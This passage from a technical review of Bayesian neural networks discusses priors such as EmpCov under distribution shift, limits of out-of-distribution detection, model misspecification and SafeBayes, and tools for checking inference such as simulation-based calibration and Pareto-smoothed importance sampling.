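If the prior is at fault, a better prior should help even when the inference method stays the same. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues designed one called EmpCov, short for "empirical covariance". It gives the weights into each first-layer unit the distribution

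$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\;\kappa\,\widehat{\Sigma}+\epsilon I),$$

where $\widehat{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\kappa$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. For a convolutional layer, $\widehat{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of the patches. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $s^2$, the prior variance is $\kappa s^2+\epsilon$. An input that is always zero in training therefore adds a variance of only $\epsilon c^2$ in use. The prior depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

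With HMC and the EmpCov prior, accuracy improved on most shifts for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and became competitive with that of the ensembles. The gains were largest on noise and on the changes of dataset. For the convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. The inference method was the same, so this is good evidence that much of the original failure was a model limit. Approximations that stay near a MAP solution, or shrink the unconstrained directions, had hidden that limit.

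The new prior did not help everywhere:

- On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, HMC was still worse than MAP.
- For the convolutional network on MNIST, brightness and fog hardly improved, and stripes became slightly worse.
- In Shift-MNIST, ten added pixels reveal the correct label in training but not in testing. EmpCov lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% and its log-likelihood from −0.60 to −1.15.

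EmpCov fails on Shift-MNIST because the misleading pixels vary a lot in the training data, so the prior allows their weights to be large. It fails on brightness and fog because adding a constant $c$ to every pixel shifts a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights, and a large shift can turn a ReLU off across the whole image. A second prior, which pulls that sum towards zero, greatly improved accuracy on brightness and fog but not on Gaussian noise. Each successful prior corrected one wrong assumption about which inputs matter. Heavier-tailed priors such as Student-t did not solve the problem.

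Cooling the posterior can have a similar effect to using a better prior. At temperature $T$, an unused weight has variance $Tv$ instead of $v$, while the stronger likelihood lets useful weights stay large. In the original HMC study, a temperature of 0.001 closed the gap to ordinary training on MNIST digits with Gaussian noise. In the later experiments, a temperature of 0.01 improved predictions on some kinds of noise but worsened them on brightness and stripe corruptions, and made little difference on average. Better predictions from a cold posterior on corrupted inputs therefore do not show that the inference was inaccurate.

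### Follow-ups and challenges

*Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) points out that EmpCov can also be described as a change to the likelihood. Ignoring $\epsilon$, giving the weights covariance $\kappa\widehat{\Sigma}$ has the same effect as keeping them independent and multiplying each input by $\widehat{\Sigma}^{1/2}$, which shrinks it along the low-variance directions. Either way, EmpCov changes the model. The paper also notes that EmpCov acts only on the first layer, and proposes ShiftMatch for corruptions that are easier to correct in later layers. *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) instead puts the randomness on the hidden units, and its analysis predicts better results under mild corruption than under severe.

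A more basic challenge is that extra uncertainty about an unfamiliar input may be correct. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, consider a logistic regression in which one input is constant in training but varies in use. They argue that uncertainty should rise because the input may turn out to matter, so they make the prior depend on the test inputs. In the classical model, the term $vc^2$ already makes the exact prediction more uncertain as $c$ grows. Their statement that a new test input does not affect predictive uncertainty in that model is true only of the distribution over weights.

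Their example does show a drawback of EmpCov. Ignoring a corner pixel is right if it carries only noise, but if it carries new information, EmpCov makes the network confident when it should not be. We can't tell from the training data which is the case, so the decision to use EmpCov has to be based on knowledge of the problem.

Slavutsky and Blei's method was more accurate than three other uncertainty methods on blurred and low-contrast CIFAR-10 images. But a tenth of the training images were also corrupted, and the comparison did not include HMC, so it does not test whether their prior would correct exact inference's poor performance on such inputs.

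Two recent studies found that methods that do well on ordinary data can also do well under shift. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) compared five stochastic-gradient samplers on the same type of ResNet as the HMC study, and they ranked in the same order on clean and corrupted images. The best sampler had an error of 12.1% on clean images and 28.7% on corrupted ones, compared with 13.3% and 29.2% for the runner-up. The 0.5-point difference on corrupted images is smaller than the variation between runs. The study did not measure how close any sampler was to HMC.

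Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, tested nine approximate methods on sleep recordings from rodents. They trained two kinds of network on ordinary mice from one source, then evaluated them on recordings from other laboratories, from mice with different genes and from rats. Most methods improved on MAP, and by more under shift than on familiar data. Deep ensembles had the best average log density under shift for both networks, at −0.30 and −0.35, compared with −0.42 and −0.39 for mean-field inference and −0.48 and −0.42 for MAP. These natural shifts are closer to practical use than artificial noise. But the study had no HMC run, and ensembles of MAP-like solutions are the methods that should be robust if the unused-weight argument is right. The results are a good reason to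 average several trained networks, but they don't show whether exact inference would have done better or worse on the same recordings.

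## Failures that come from the prior or the likelihood

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayes' rule does not guarantee that an exact posterior will be uncertain about inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a model contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and $g$ generates the data. Once the data rule out $h$, the exact posterior puts all its probability on $g$, which leaves no uncertainty about the function's value at any input, even far from the training data.

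This doesn't take many observations. If the two functions differ by 1 at every training input and the noise has standard deviation 1, each observation adds 0.5 on average to the log odds for $g$. After 20 observations, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. At a distant input where the functions differ by 10, the remaining standard deviation is about 0.07.

The certainty is correct if $g$ still holds at the distant input. It is a failure if the true function changes there, or if a user relies on the uncertainty to flag unfamiliar inputs (out-of-distribution detection). More accurate inference would not fix either failure.

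### Uncertainty depends on the prior over functions

A neural network can represent far more than two functions, and in the experiment with two clusters in two dimensions, near-exact inference did become more uncertain in the gap. The size of the increase depends on which functions the prior makes plausible. The table gives the exact variance of $f(x)$ under four priors, again with observations at −1 and 1 and noise variance 0.01. Each prior gives $f(0)$ a variance of 1. The RBF (radial basis function) kernel is $k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, and the periodic kernel, $e^{-2\sin^2(\pi(x-x')/2)}$, allows only functions that repeat every 2 units.

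| Prior over functions | At −1 and 1 | At 0 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| Infinitely wide ReLU network | 0.010 | 0.138 | 1.57 |
| RBF kernel | 0.010 | 0.358 | 0.982 |
| Periodic kernel | 0.005 | 0.982 | 0.005 |

All the variances come from exact inference on the same inputs. With the periodic prior, the variance is as low at 3 as at the observations, and it would be just as low at 1,001.

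D'Angelo and Henning explain the RBF result by writing the exact variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)] = k(x_*,x_*)-\sum_i\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the $\beta_i$ depend on the inputs and the noise level. For an RBF kernel, the first term is constant and the second fades with distance from the training points. The variance therefore behaves roughly like a constant minus an estimate of the density of the data, which is what a detector needs. The ReLU kernel has neither property. Its prior variance grows with the size of the input, and its covariances do not simply fall with distance.

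One experiment used 20 points from a mixture of two Gaussians centred at $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,2)$, and treated the task as regression so that the Gaussian-process solution was exact. With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low near the data and high elsewhere. An infinitely wide network with cosine units behaved almost identically, as did one with RBF units, except that its uncertainty fell towards the edges of the plot. With ReLU units, the network fitted the training points well, but its uncertainty did not reflect where the data were. On a second dataset of two concentric rings, ReLU networks had too little uncertainty in the centre and between the rings.

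Finite networks sampled with HMC gave maps similar to those from the exact infinite-width solution, and this agreement makes the result credible. The HMC runs alone would be weak evidence because the sampler may have moved too little. For networks of width 100, each path had 50 steps of size 0.0001, so with the usual unit-variance momentum it would move a weight by about 0.005. A random walk of 5,000 such paths would cover about 0.35, while the prior standard deviation of the biases was 1.

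These findings are compatible with those of Foong and colleagues, who used a similar pair of clusters but a prior that gave the function a standard deviation of 10 to 15 there. D'Angelo and Henning's prior gives less than 2 by their kernel formula, so there is much less prior uncertainty to recover in the gap. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also a harder test than showing extra uncertainty in one gap, because a network can be more uncertain in the gap than at the neighbouring data and still be more certain about some unfamiliar inputs than about some familiar ones.

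D'Angelo and Henning found the same weakness in classification, again with HMC. The sampled ReLU networks made similar predictions in parts of the plane that had no data, while predictions there varied among the sampled cosine networks and among the sampled RBF networks. The ReLU network had 5 hidden units and the others had 100 and 500, so the difference in size may explain some of this.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

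The usual detection score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Izmailov and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as the unfamiliar data. They report 0.881 for HMC and 0.991 for the Mahalanobis method, a specialised detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. HMC therefore ranked about 12% of pairs wrongly, and the Mahalanobis method about 1%.

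The RBF kernel's advantage in two dimensions does not carry over to images. D'Angelo and Henning trained exact Gaussian processes to tell apart two handwritten digits, using 1,000 images, and then measured detection of the other eight digits and of pictures of clothing. These are averages over five pairs of digits:

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
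| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The scores for other digits varied by about 0.06 between pairs, so most of the differences in that column mean little. On clothing, the ReLU kernel was slightly better than the best RBF kernel. The RBF kernel relies on pixel-by-pixel distance, which is a poor measure of similarity between images, and some clothing pictures were closer to the training digits than some test digits were. The ReLU kernel instead gave its most certain predictions for images that often barely looked like digits.

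A prior that predicts well can also be poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. D'Angelo and Henning compared a periodic kernel with an RBF kernel on a sine-wave regression problem. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), and its log evidence was higher by 4.1, a Bayes factor of about 58. But its error bars stayed narrow far outside the data, which made them useless for detection. Choosing between these priors by evidence or test error would therefore select the worse detector.

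We therefore cannot use a detection score to rank approximations to the posterior unless we know that the exact posterior detects well on that task. If it detects poorly, an approximation that is further from it may score better.

### Are priors over weights arbitrary?

In an online essay, Gelada and Buckman argue that common weight priors may give no useful uncertainty. A large network can perfectly fit a training set with wrongly labelled examples added, so some weight setting fits the real training data but is wrong elsewhere. This setting has the same likelihood on the real training data as one that generalises well, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds.

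As an extreme case, suppose there are ten inputs with labels 0 or 1, and the prior gives equal probability to all 1,024 labellings. After six labels are known, 16 labellings remain. Half of them give the label 1 at any unseen input, so the probability of a 1 there is still 1/2, as it was before any labels were known.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't show that real networks have such priors. Gelada and Buckman offer only informal arguments that current priors fail to favour functions that generalise. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov defend these priors, arguing that a vague prior over weights becomes a structured prior over functions when combined with the network's architecture. They also point out that Gaussian processes can fit random labels, so a model with this ability can still prefer simpler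 functions.

The table of four priors supports this point. Two observations cut the ReLU network's variance at 0 from 1 to 0.138, which would be impossible if its prior treated inputs as unrelated. HMC's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images is further evidence that the priors favour useful functions.

*Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) argues that practitioners choose network priors ad hoc, and that a wrong prior can outweigh the data when there are few observations per weight. D'Angelo and Henning used HMC to fit the same network under two priors, one whose variance shrinks with network width and one with a fixed variance. Both fitted the data well, but their error bars away from the data were very different.

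The form of a weight prior is also a poor guide to its effect on functions. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* studies networks with more hidden units than the task needs, in which many weight settings can represent the same function. Consider a ReLU unit with one input, no bias, input weight $u$ and output weight $w$. Scaling $u$ up and $w$ down by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, and the smallest Gaussian penalty among these settings is

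$$\min \tfrac12(u^2+w^2)=|uw|.$$

At the MAP estimate, the Gaussian prior therefore penalises the unit's contribution in proportion to its size rather than its square, as a Laplace prior on that contribution would.

One alternative is to choose a prior over functions and then find weights that match it. D'Angelo and Henning point out that such methods need a set of inputs on which to enforce the match. Their example is the ridgelet prior, which makes a network approximate a chosen Gaussian process on a bounded region. Unfamiliar inputs are likely to lie outside that region, where sampled functions need not resemble the process. In 2025, Slavutsky and Blei proposed a prior that depends on the test inputs, which avoids fixing the region beforehand but requires having those inputs when making the prediction. In Fisher and Marzouk's 2025 experiments, constructed settings that fitted the data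 equally well gave several separate predictions, so the choice between them depended on the prior.

### When no setting of the model is right

A posterior only compares a model's parameter values with one another, so it can concentrate almost entirely on one value even when all of them are wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only a 10% or a 90% chance of heads and starts with equal odds. Before any tosses, its average prediction is 50%, which is correct. Each head multiplies the odds for 90% by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the odds for 90% are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one. With 45 heads, the odds for 10% would be just as high.

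In this example, the two settings are equally bad. But even when one setting is clearly best, exact inference may not find it at any reasonable sample size, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) show in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

They fitted linear regressions with up to 50 input variables and a constant noise variance. For each observation, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, all inputs and the output were exactly zero. On tails, the inputs were standard normal and the output was

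$$y = 0.1(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\tfrac1{20}).$$

The model contains the true regression function. Its only error is assuming that the noise variance is constant, and the best single value for that variance is 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20. The zero points look harmless because they lie exactly on the true function.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, standard Bayesian inference put most of its probability on regressions with far too many variables. It predicted badly and underestimated its errors. It recovered only at large sample sizes, and it needed more data when the model allowed 100 variables than when it allowed fewer. When they gave every observation the same noise variance of 1/40 and kept the priors, standard inference worked very well in both cases.

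The failure arises because an average of bad regressions can describe the noise better than the best single regression. In a polynomial version, the curves in the posterior were close together near zero, where half the data lay, and spread apart elsewhere. Their average therefore had a small variance at zero and a large one away from it, much like the real noise. No single setting of the model can reproduce this pattern, so the average gets a good log score even though the curves in it are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

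The SafeBayes remedy raises the likelihood to a power $\eta<1$, called the learning rate, and leaves the prior alone. In the polynomial example with 100 observations, it chose a rate of about 0.4, or a likelihood temperature of 2.5. The posterior therefore needed warming, whereas in the cold posterior effect, cooling improves predictions. A wrong likelihood can make the best temperature higher or lower than 1.

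SafeBayes chooses $\eta$ by predicting each observation from the earlier ones. It averages the log losses of the individual regressions in the posterior, so a posterior made up of bad regressions scores poorly even if their averaged prediction is good. The ordinary Bayesian evidence scores the averaged prediction instead, and choosing $\eta$ by it failed badly.

SafeBayes also helped in one case where the likelihood was right. In a regression that always used all 50 variables, the variance of the true coefficients was about a thousandth of the prior variance, and SafeBayes predicted better than standard inference. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the coefficients from the prior instead, standard inference was at least as good as any other method.

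### How general is the example?

Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and do not prove that inference would fail forever with infinitely many variables. One alternative prior worked well with half the points at zero, but it failed when that share rose a little. Fixing the noise variance well above its best value also prevented the problem. The failure was smaller when the easy points had a little noise of their own. The problem also appears in real data. Grünwald and van Ommen cite work by Rianne de Heide in which SafeBayes clearly outperformed standard inference on temperatures in Seattle and air pollution in London.

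In *Bernstein–von Mises Theorem and Misspecified Models*, Bochkina (2022) attributes the failure partly to the prior settings, including a scale of 40 for the noise variance. Under Grünwald and van Ommen's formula, that scale would make the estimated noise variance at least 0.8 after 100 observations, which is at least 32 times its best value. The model would then be underconfident about noise, which is hard to reconcile with the overconfidence Grünwald and van Ommen report. The 40 may be a misprint for 1/40. Bochkina's version also leaves out the feature that causes hypercompression, because its noise does not depend on the inputs and it has no points fixed at zero.

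*On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) proves that, in a broad class of density estimation models, a posterior can fail to converge to the true distribution only if the prior encodes implausibly precise knowledge of that distribution. This result is more reassuring, but it does not solve the problem in the regression example, where the true distribution lies outside the model and the best available setting can have a large prior probability.

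*On the Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Neural Networks* (2021), by Yijie Zhang and Eric Nalisnick, extends the example to Bayesian neural networks. The inconsistency appeared under HMC, but variational inference removed it, as Bochkina also notes. A plausible reason is that mean-field inference favours solutions that leave many units at the prior, which could keep it from using unnecessary complexity. In that case, an approximation error would be offsetting an error in the likelihood.

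A 2020 blog post, *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, reports examples from ordinary linear regression in which the exact posterior predicted worse than an automatic variational approximation. In such cases, replacing the approximation with HMC would make the inference more accurate but the predictions worse.

### More data and the remaining errors

Wang and Blei proved that the difference between variational and exact predictions vanishes as data accumulate, while the error from a wrong model remains. The difference vanishes because the exact posterior concentrates at a single point. A distribution concentrated at one point has no correlations, so the mean-field family contains it.

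The basic theorem requires a single best parameter setting, a fixed number of parameters, positive prior density around the best setting and a log-likelihood that is smooth near it. Networks with interchangeable units don't meet the first condition. Grünwald and van Ommen's example shows that even a simple model may need a lot of data.

The epistemic uncertainty can be inaccurate even when the theorem applies. In the straight-line example with inputs 1, 2 and 3, if each input is observed 100 times, the exact variance of the function at $x=-2$ is 0.081 and the mean-field variance is 0.0062. The exact variance is 13 times the mean-field variance, up from 4.4 times with one observation per input. But adding the noise variance of 1 gives predictive variances of 1.081 and 1.006, and the total variation distance between the two predictions is only about 0.02. The difference can be ignored when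 forecasting, but not when using the function's uncertainty to choose the next measurement.

A wrong noise model also makes exact error bars wrong, even after the posterior has found the best setting. Let $D$ be the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at that setting, and $V$ the covariance of the log-likelihood's gradient there. Bochkina's review gives two covariances for large datasets:

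$$\text{posterior: } D^{-1},\qquad \text{actual error of the estimate: } D^{-1}VD^{-1}.$$

The posterior variance and the actual error variance agree if the model is right, because then $V=D$. In the regression with half the points at zero, only the noisy points carry information about the slopes, and their noise variance is twice the variance in the model. The actual error variance of each slope estimate is therefore twice its posterior variance, and a 95% interval covers the best slope only about 83% of the time, however much data there is.

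Raising the temperature to 2 would correct these slopes. A single temperature is not enough when several parameters need different corrections. Bochkina describes a bootstrap alternative, which repeatedly gives the observations random weights and refits the model. For large datasets, the refitted estimates have the correct covariance $D^{-1}VD^{-1}$.

Maria Cervera and colleagues found in *Uncertainty Estimation under Model Misspecification in Neural Network Regression* (2021) that a neural network with the wrong noise distribution misrepresents the noise, and that Bayesian inference over its weights then gives unreliable epistemic uncertainty too. Regression is especially prone to this problem because the usual Gaussian likelihood fixes the shape of the noise and often its variance, whereas a classifier can output any set of class probabilities at each input.

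### Testing the model itself

A posterior predictive check asks whether the fitted model could have produced data like those observed. It starts by drawing a weight setting from the posterior and simulating new outputs, including noise, at the training inputs. After many repetitions, one compares a chosen statistic $S$ of the simulated outputs with its observed value:

$$p=\Pr\big(S(y^{\text{rep}})\ge S(y)\mid\mathcal{D}\big).$$

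A value near 0 or 1 indicates a feature of the data that the model does not reproduce.

Whether a check detects the problem depends on the statistic it uses. In the regression with half the points at zero, the best setting has the correct average squared error, so it would pass a check on that average. It would still fail a check on only the points at zero, because their observed squared errors are all 0 and the simulated ones average 1/40.

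These checks can miss errors for two reasons. First, they reuse the data used to fit the model, which can make them far too easy to pass. For one observation $y$ with noise variance 1 and a flat prior on its mean, the simulated values are centred on $y$, so a check on the value itself gives $p=0.5$ whatever $y$ is. Checking against held-out data avoids this problem. Second, the checks cannot find errors where there are no observations. The straight line fitted to two outputs of 3 at −1 and 1 reproduces both, but at 0 it predicts 3, while the true curve $3x^2$ is 0. Finding such an error requires new data from the gap or a reason to doubt the prior.

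The check requires accurate inference, because otherwise an approximation error may look like a fault in the model. In the earlier example with 1,024 features, mean-field inference gave a variance of 0.91 where the exact value was 0.01. Data simulated from that approximation could look far too variable even though the model was correct.

Grünwald and van Ommen use two further measures. The self-confidence ratio divides the actual mean squared error by the error predicted by the model. A ratio above 1 indicates overconfidence, though an average over all inputs can hide opposite errors in different regions. They also compare the cumulative log loss of the Bayesian average with that of the best single setting. If the prior and likelihood were right, the average would beat a setting drawn from the prior by $K$ or more with probability at most $e^{-K}$. In one run, the average beat the best setting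 by about 30 after 90 observations, which would have a probability below $10^{-13}$ under that assumption. This test is mainly useful in simulations, because one rarely knows the best setting for real data.

To find the cause of a failed check, one changes the prior or the likelihood and keeps the inference method fixed. Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise constant but kept the priors and exact formulas, which identified the noise assumption as the cause. On real data, the equivalent change is to let the model's noise variance depend on the input. With HMC, a new prior or likelihood also changes the shape of the posterior, so a step size and run length that worked before may no longer be adequate, and the convergence checks need repeating for each version of the model.

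## Checking the inference with simulated data and importance weights

For many networks nobody can compute a reference posterior, or nobody can tell whether the sampler has converged. Two kinds of test work without a reference posterior. The first runs the inference on data simulated from the model. The second draws points from the approximation and compares the approximation's density with the posterior's at those points.

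*Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) points out that a bad result on real data may come from either the computation or the model. Simulated data remove this ambiguity because, when the true parameters are drawn from the prior and the data from the likelihood, the model is correct by construction. Any miscalibration must then come from the inference or its code. One simulation is not enough to detect it, because a correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20 and an interval that is far too wide almost never misses it.

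### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turn this idea into a test, known as SBC:

1. Draw a parameter setting $\tilde\theta$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the likelihood at $\tilde\theta$. For regression, this means simulating new outputs at the real inputs.
3. Run the inference on the simulated data and draw $L$ samples $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L$ from the result.
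4. Choose a quantity $f$, such as one parameter or the prediction at one input, and record the rank of its true value among the samples:

$$r=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\theta_l)<f(\tilde\theta)\big].$$

5. Repeat many times and test whether all the ranks from 0 to $L$ occur equally often.

Exact inference gives uniform ranks. Drawing parameters from the prior and then data from the likelihood gives the same joint distribution as drawing data first and then parameters from the exact posterior. Given the data, the true setting is therefore distributed like another draw from the exact posterior, so it is equally likely to take any of the $L+1$ positions among the $L$ posterior draws.

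The shape of the histogram shows what is wrong. If it is U-shaped, the true value falls among the extreme samples too often, so the approximation is too narrow on average. A hump in the middle means the approximation is too wide on average. If the histogram slopes up towards high ranks, the samples are too low, and if it slopes down, they are too high. Correlated samples from a Markov chain also produce spikes at both ends, so the chain needs thinning first. Variational samples are independent, so they don't have this problem.

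Most of the computation goes into refitting the model to each simulated dataset. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations per histogram bin, so a 20-bin histogram needs about 400 fits, which can run in parallel. This is feasible for variational inference on a small network, but not for the HMC runs on image classifiers described earlier.

A test may fail because of a fault in the algorithm, the model code or the simulator code, and the failure doesn't show which. A pass means that intervals for the tested quantity have the right coverage on average over the prior, so errors in opposite directions on different datasets can cancel.

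Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, applied the test to mean-field inference in a linear regression with 100 coefficients and 10,000 observations. They used 1,000 simulated datasets. The histograms for the two coefficients they show were symmetric, so the estimates were centred correctly, but U-shaped, so the variances were too small. The histogram for the noise level was lopsided, which showed that the method overestimated it.

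### The verdict depends on the quantity

In the straight-line example with inputs 1, 2 and 3, we can work out the ranks without simulation. The mean-field fit has the exact mean, so the ranks depend only on the ratio of its variance to the exact variance. The table gives the coverage of a nominal 95% interval and the share of true values that land in the lowest or highest tenth of the approximation. Under exact inference, that share would be 20%.

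| Quantity | Coverage | Share in outer tenths | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 78.5% | 42% | U-shaped |
| $f(2)$ | 99% | 9% | Humped |
| $f(-2)$ | 65% | 54% | U-shaped |
| $f(0.92)$ | 95% | 20% | Flat |

The same approximation can be overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, depending on which quantity we test. The exact and mean-field variances are equal at 0.92, so testing only $f(0.92)$ would reveal no error, however many simulations we ran. About 100 simulations would expose the errors in the slope and $f(-2)$. Underconfidence at $f(2)$ is harder to establish from coverage, because even a correct 95% interval would cover the truth in at least 99 of 100 simulations about 4% of the time.

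More seriously, the test can miss an algorithm that ignores the data. If the algorithm returns the prior, the true slope and the samples come from the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that the test can detect this if the ranked quantity depends on the data as well as the parameters. They recommend the joint likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$. In the straight-line example, the squared residuals sum to 3 on average at the true parameters but to 37 at parameters drawn from the prior, so the true parameters would nearly always have a higher likelihood than the samples.

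However, checking the likelihood alone is not enough. For samples from the mean-field fit, the average sum is 3.475, which is close enough to the correct value of 3 that detecting the difference would take many simulations. Checking predictions away from the data, such as $f(-2)$, reveals the error with far fewer simulations.

### Testing predictions in a network

A network's individual weights are poor quantities to test because its hidden units are interchangeable. Suppose unit 7 of the network that generated the data corresponds to unit 31 of the fitted one. A mean-field fit that covers only this arrangement will rank the true weights of unit 7 against samples for a unit with a different function, so the histogram will look badly wrong even if the predictions are perfect. An exact posterior would pass because it includes every arrangement, but the test would penalise the mean-field fit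 for an error that has no effect on predictions.

It is better to test $f(x)$ at chosen inputs among the data, in the gap and beyond the data, again without observation noise. A few fits are enough to find a severe failure. If the error bars in the gap are ten times too narrow, as Foong and colleagues often found, a correctly centred nominal 95% interval covers the truth only about 16% of the time, or in about 3 of 20 simulations instead of 19.

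The tested quantities should also include the likelihood. Otherwise, the very wide mean-field tanh networks that ignore the data would pass a test of $f(x)$ at every input.

The prior also determines which datasets the test uses. Gelman and colleagues warn that modellers often choose priors wider than their actual beliefs, so some simulated datasets are absurd. In one air-pollution model, the simulated air was denser than a black hole. A standard Gaussian prior on every weight of a deep network causes the same problem. An algorithm that fails on such data might still work on realistic data, so Gelman and colleagues suggest estimating the parameters from the real data, widening those estimates slightly and using the result as the prior for the simulations.

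### Simulating near the observed data

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the posterior from the real data in place of the prior. The method draws a parameter setting $\theta'$ from that posterior, simulates new data from it, and refits the model to the real and simulated data together. Under exact inference, $\theta'$ is one more draw from the new posterior, so its rank is again uniform. The test needs about as many fits as ordinary SBC, each on a larger dataset, but it concentrates on the region of parameter space that matters for the data at hand.

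Ordinary SBC and posterior SBC can disagree in either direction. In a model with 50 groups of five observations, inference failed only in a small part of the parameter space. Ordinary SBC, which averages over the whole prior, missed the problem even with many simulations, but posterior SBC detected it. In a predator-prey model, ordinary SBC reported problems that disappeared after conditioning on the observed data.

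Säilynoja and colleagues argue that the first set of draws need not come from the true posterior, because an error at either stage should disturb the ranks. This holds in the straight-line example, but the test loses much of its power. Suppose the simulated data are three new observations at inputs 1, 2 and 3, and both stages use the mean-field fit. A nominal 95% interval for the slope then covers $\theta'$ in about 88% of simulations, compared with 71% if $\theta'$ came from the exact posterior. Coverage is higher with the mean-field draws because they stay too close to the centre. If a method is suspected of overconfidence, a mild U shape in posterior SBC may therefore indicate a larger error than the shape suggests.

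### Recalibrating the intervals

Simulated data can also be used to correct an approximation. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, run SBC and record how far each true value lies from the approximate mean $m$, in units of the approximate standard deviation $s$:

$$z=\frac{f(\tilde\theta)-m}{s}.$$

If the inference is calibrated, these scores have a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation is 2, the method doubles the width of the interval computed from the real data. A second version searches for the width that gives the right coverage at a chosen level.

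As a check, they narrowed an exact posterior by a factor of three, and the $z$-score method recovered a factor of 3.08. They then tried variational inference on the "eight schools" model, a standard example that combines estimates of a teaching programme's effect at eight schools. With 1,000 simulated datasets, both versions widened the intervals for the average effect by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.6. Part of this widening compensates for off-centre approximate means rather than for intervals that were too narrow.

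Each quantity needs its own factor. In the straight-line example, the factors are 1.58 for the slope, 0.75 for $f(2)$ and 2.11 for $f(-2)$. The approximate interval for $f(2)$ is already too wide, and applying the slope's factor would make it about twice as wide as the exact one. A network needs a separate factor at every test input, although one set of fits can supply them all. The method is also designed only to give correct coverage on average. An approximation that returns the prior already has that coverage, so recalibration would not change it.

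Drawing the true values from the posterior instead of the prior, with no other change, gives wrong results even when the inference is exact. Let $\theta$ have a standard normal prior, and observe $y=1$ with noise variance 1. The exact posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. Data simulated from it centre on 0.5, and a refit that starts from the original prior pulls the estimate towards zero a second time, to 0.25 on average. Recalibration corrects for this apparent bias and moves the real posterior to a mean of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.61. Posterior SBC avoids the problem because its refits include the observed data. Cai and colleagues think the simpler procedure may still work approximately in models with many similar groups, where draws for the groups resemble draws from the prior.

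### Importance weights and k-hat

A much less costly test needs no refitting. Draw $S$ samples from the approximation $q$ and compute for each one the ratio

$$w_s=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta_s)\,p(\theta_s)}{q(\theta_s)}.$$

The numerator of each importance weight is the posterior density times the evidence, which is unknown but the same for every sample. If $q$ is exact, all the weights are equal. If $q$ is too narrow, a few samples far from its centre have very large weights, because the posterior puts much more probability there than $q$ does.

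Importance sampling uses these weights to correct estimates. The average of any quantity $h$ under the posterior is approximately $\sum_s w_s h(\theta_s)/\sum_s w_s$. This becomes unreliable when a handful of weights dominate the sums. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, measure the danger by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights, about 190 of them if $S=4{,}000$. Above a threshold $u$, its density is

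$$p(w)=\frac1\sigma\Big(1+k\,\frac{w-u}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/k-1}.$$

The estimated shape, $\hat k$ ("k-hat"), indicates how heavy the tail is. Below 0.5, the weights have finite variance. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the estimates are still usable if one replaces the largest weights with their expected values under the fitted distribution, the smoothing that gives the method its name. Above 0.7, Vehtari and colleagues recommend that software issue a warning.

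The threshold is based on the number of samples needed. *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues, 2021) reports that this number grows in proportion to $\exp\{k/(1-k)^2\}$. This expression is about 7 at $k=0.5$, 2,400 at 0.7 and 500 million at 0.8.

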